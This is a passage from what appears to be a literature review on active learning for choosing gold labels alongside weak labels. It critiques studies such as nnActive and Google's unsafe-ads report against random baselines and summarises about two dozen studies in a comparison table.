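Newer benchmarks are more favourable to uncertainty sampling. *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (2025) finds that the older uncertainty rules beat random selection by a statistically significant margin, while coverage rules such as core-set selection did not do so consistently. The rules that worked well on a given dataset performed about equally. But every selection rule helped far less than adding altered copies of the labelled examples to the training data and also learning from unlabelled examples. A company with 10,000 weak labels should expect a similar result and get its training on those labels right before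 it works on selection.

Results on small text datasets support the doubts about selection. *ALPET* (2025) trained models to find Wikipedia sentences that need a citation, in languages with little labelled data. It tested the hypothesis that selection would beat random sampling and rejected it. Some selection rules beat random sampling in particular cases, but three did not beat it at any number of labels.

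In medical imaging, the measured benefit of selection depends heavily on the design of the random baseline. *nnActive* (2025) tests rules that choose small blocks of three-dimensional scans for experts to outline. Every rule consistently beat plain random selection. But most of a scan is background, so the benchmark also includes an improved random baseline that draws a third or two thirds of its blocks from areas containing the structures of interest. This baseline often beat the selection rules, and on one dataset random selection generally did better than all of them.

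A follow-up, *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026), introduces a method called ClaSP PE and tests it on the same benchmark. ClaSP PE is the only selection rule that beats the improved random baselines on average over 24 settings. But the baseline that takes two thirds of its blocks from relevant areas was significantly better than ClaSP PE in roughly 20% of comparisons.

The company can improve its own random arm in the same way at no cost, by sampling at random within each group of weak labels. If an elaborate rule beats plain random sampling but not random sampling within groups, the company doesn't need it.

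### Google's 10,000-fold reduction

Krause and Chang's report on unsafe ads had no comparison arm with equally good labels on randomly selected examples, so the 10,000-fold reduction in its title does not measure how many labels selection saved.

The 10,000-fold figure refers to larger models that Google uses in production, and the report gives no scores for them. In the experiments it describes, training data shrank by a few hundredfold. The report lists about 400 training and 250 evaluation labels for the easier task (650 in total), and about 250 and 150 for the harder one (400 in total). Pairs of experts rated the examples, so the number of judgements was higher than these totals.

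The evaluation may also have favoured the selected data. Google split the expert labels at random into a training set and an evaluation set, so both consisted of ads that the procedure had picked as confusing. Models trained on the selected ads were therefore tested on the same kind of ad. The report does not compare the models on randomly drawn ads, which would show how they perform on ordinary traffic.

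Label quality clearly mattered, since Krause and Chang say that expert labels reliably beat the crowdsourced ones only when the experts' agreement, measured by kappa, was above 0.8. The missing random arm would have cost little compared with the rest of the project. Google could have drawn 400 ads at random, half from those the first model classified as clickbait and half from those it classified as benign, which would have reduced the shortage of clickbait in a plain random draw.

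### The studies side by side

The company needs evidence from tests in which both arms trained on the same weak labels and the gold labels for one arm were chosen at random. Mallen and Belrose ran such a test on language models, and Wu and colleagues ran one on small image networks. Biegel and colleagues ran a similar test, but items in their random arm did not all have an equal chance of being chosen. In the table, "weak labels" means that the model or estimate used them, and "varied" means that the study had no single budget.

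| Study | Task | Gold budget | Weak labels | Comparison arm | Result of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallen and Belrose | Yes/no language questions | About 135 | Yes | Random | 2 points higher, within the noise |
| Wu and colleagues | Images with 60% wrong labels | 20 to 50 | Yes | Random | 5 to 9 points higher |
| Biegel and colleagues | Object positions, spam | Up to about 100 | Yes | Active learning without weak labels | 4 to 7 labels did the work of 27 to 66 |
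| Bernhardt and colleagues | X-rays, photographs | Enough for 90% correct labels | Yes | Random | 60% to 67% fewer corrections; no random arm for model accuracy |
| Lin and colleagues | Photographs, cars, irony | 10% to 34% of the pool | Yes | All labels from people | 0.7 to 2.0 points lower |
| Chen, Sankararaman and colleagues | Distorted digits | Varied | Yes | Random, without weak labels | About 60% fewer labels |
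| Khanal and colleagues | Tissue images | 300 | Yes | All labels correct | About equal |
| Karamanolakis and colleagues | Six text tasks | 10 to 100 questions | Yes | Active learning on examples only | 10 questions did better than 100 |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | Scoring chatbot answers | 400 to 4,800 | Yes, from the proxy | Random | Ahead in 15 of 24 comparisons |
| Krause and Chang | Unsafe ads | 400 to 650 | For selection only | 100,000 crowd labels | Better with the larger model, equal with the smaller |
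| Hakimi and colleagues | Hostile comments | 530 | No | Random | No reliable gain |
| Mussmann and Liang | 21 yes/no datasets | Up to 1,000 | No | Random | At least two thirds fewer labels where error was below 10% |
| Kolossov and colleagues | Cars in photographs | About 13,700 | No | Whole pool of 34,345 | About equal |
| Hacohen and colleagues | Photographs | 1 to 10 per class per round | No | Random | Higher accuracy, partly from covering every class |
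| Hacohen and Weinshall | Photographs | 200 to 30,000 | No | Random | 2 to 3 points higher at 200, none at 8,000, 1 at 30,000 |
| Bae and colleagues | Photographs | 100 or 1,000 per round | No | Other selection rules | Coverage best in small rounds, uncertainty in large ones |
| Pandia and colleagues | Everyday reasoning | 1% to 75% of the data | No | Random | Hard examples often no better; one per cluster about equal |
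| Matsuo and colleagues | Photographs | 3,000 units | Coarse but correct | Active learning with full labels only | 40% less of the budget |
| Goh and Mueller | Robot steering and others | Varied | No | No repeat labels | At least as good |
| *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* | Several datasets | Varied | No | Random | Uncertainty better, coverage inconsistent |
| *ALPET* | Missing citations | Varied | No | Random | No consistent gain |
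| *nnActive* | Medical scans | Varied | No | Plain and improved random | Beat the first, often lost to the second |
| Zrnic and Candès | Estimates from surveys and proteins | Varied | Yes | Uniform sampling, same predictions | 20% to over 60% fewer labels for an estimate |
| Ma and Candès | Estimates from medical images | Varied | Yes | Random, without predictions | As precise as up to nearly three times the labels |
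| Unell and colleagues | Checking a model judge | Varied | Yes | Random | 32.5% fewer labels for an estimate |
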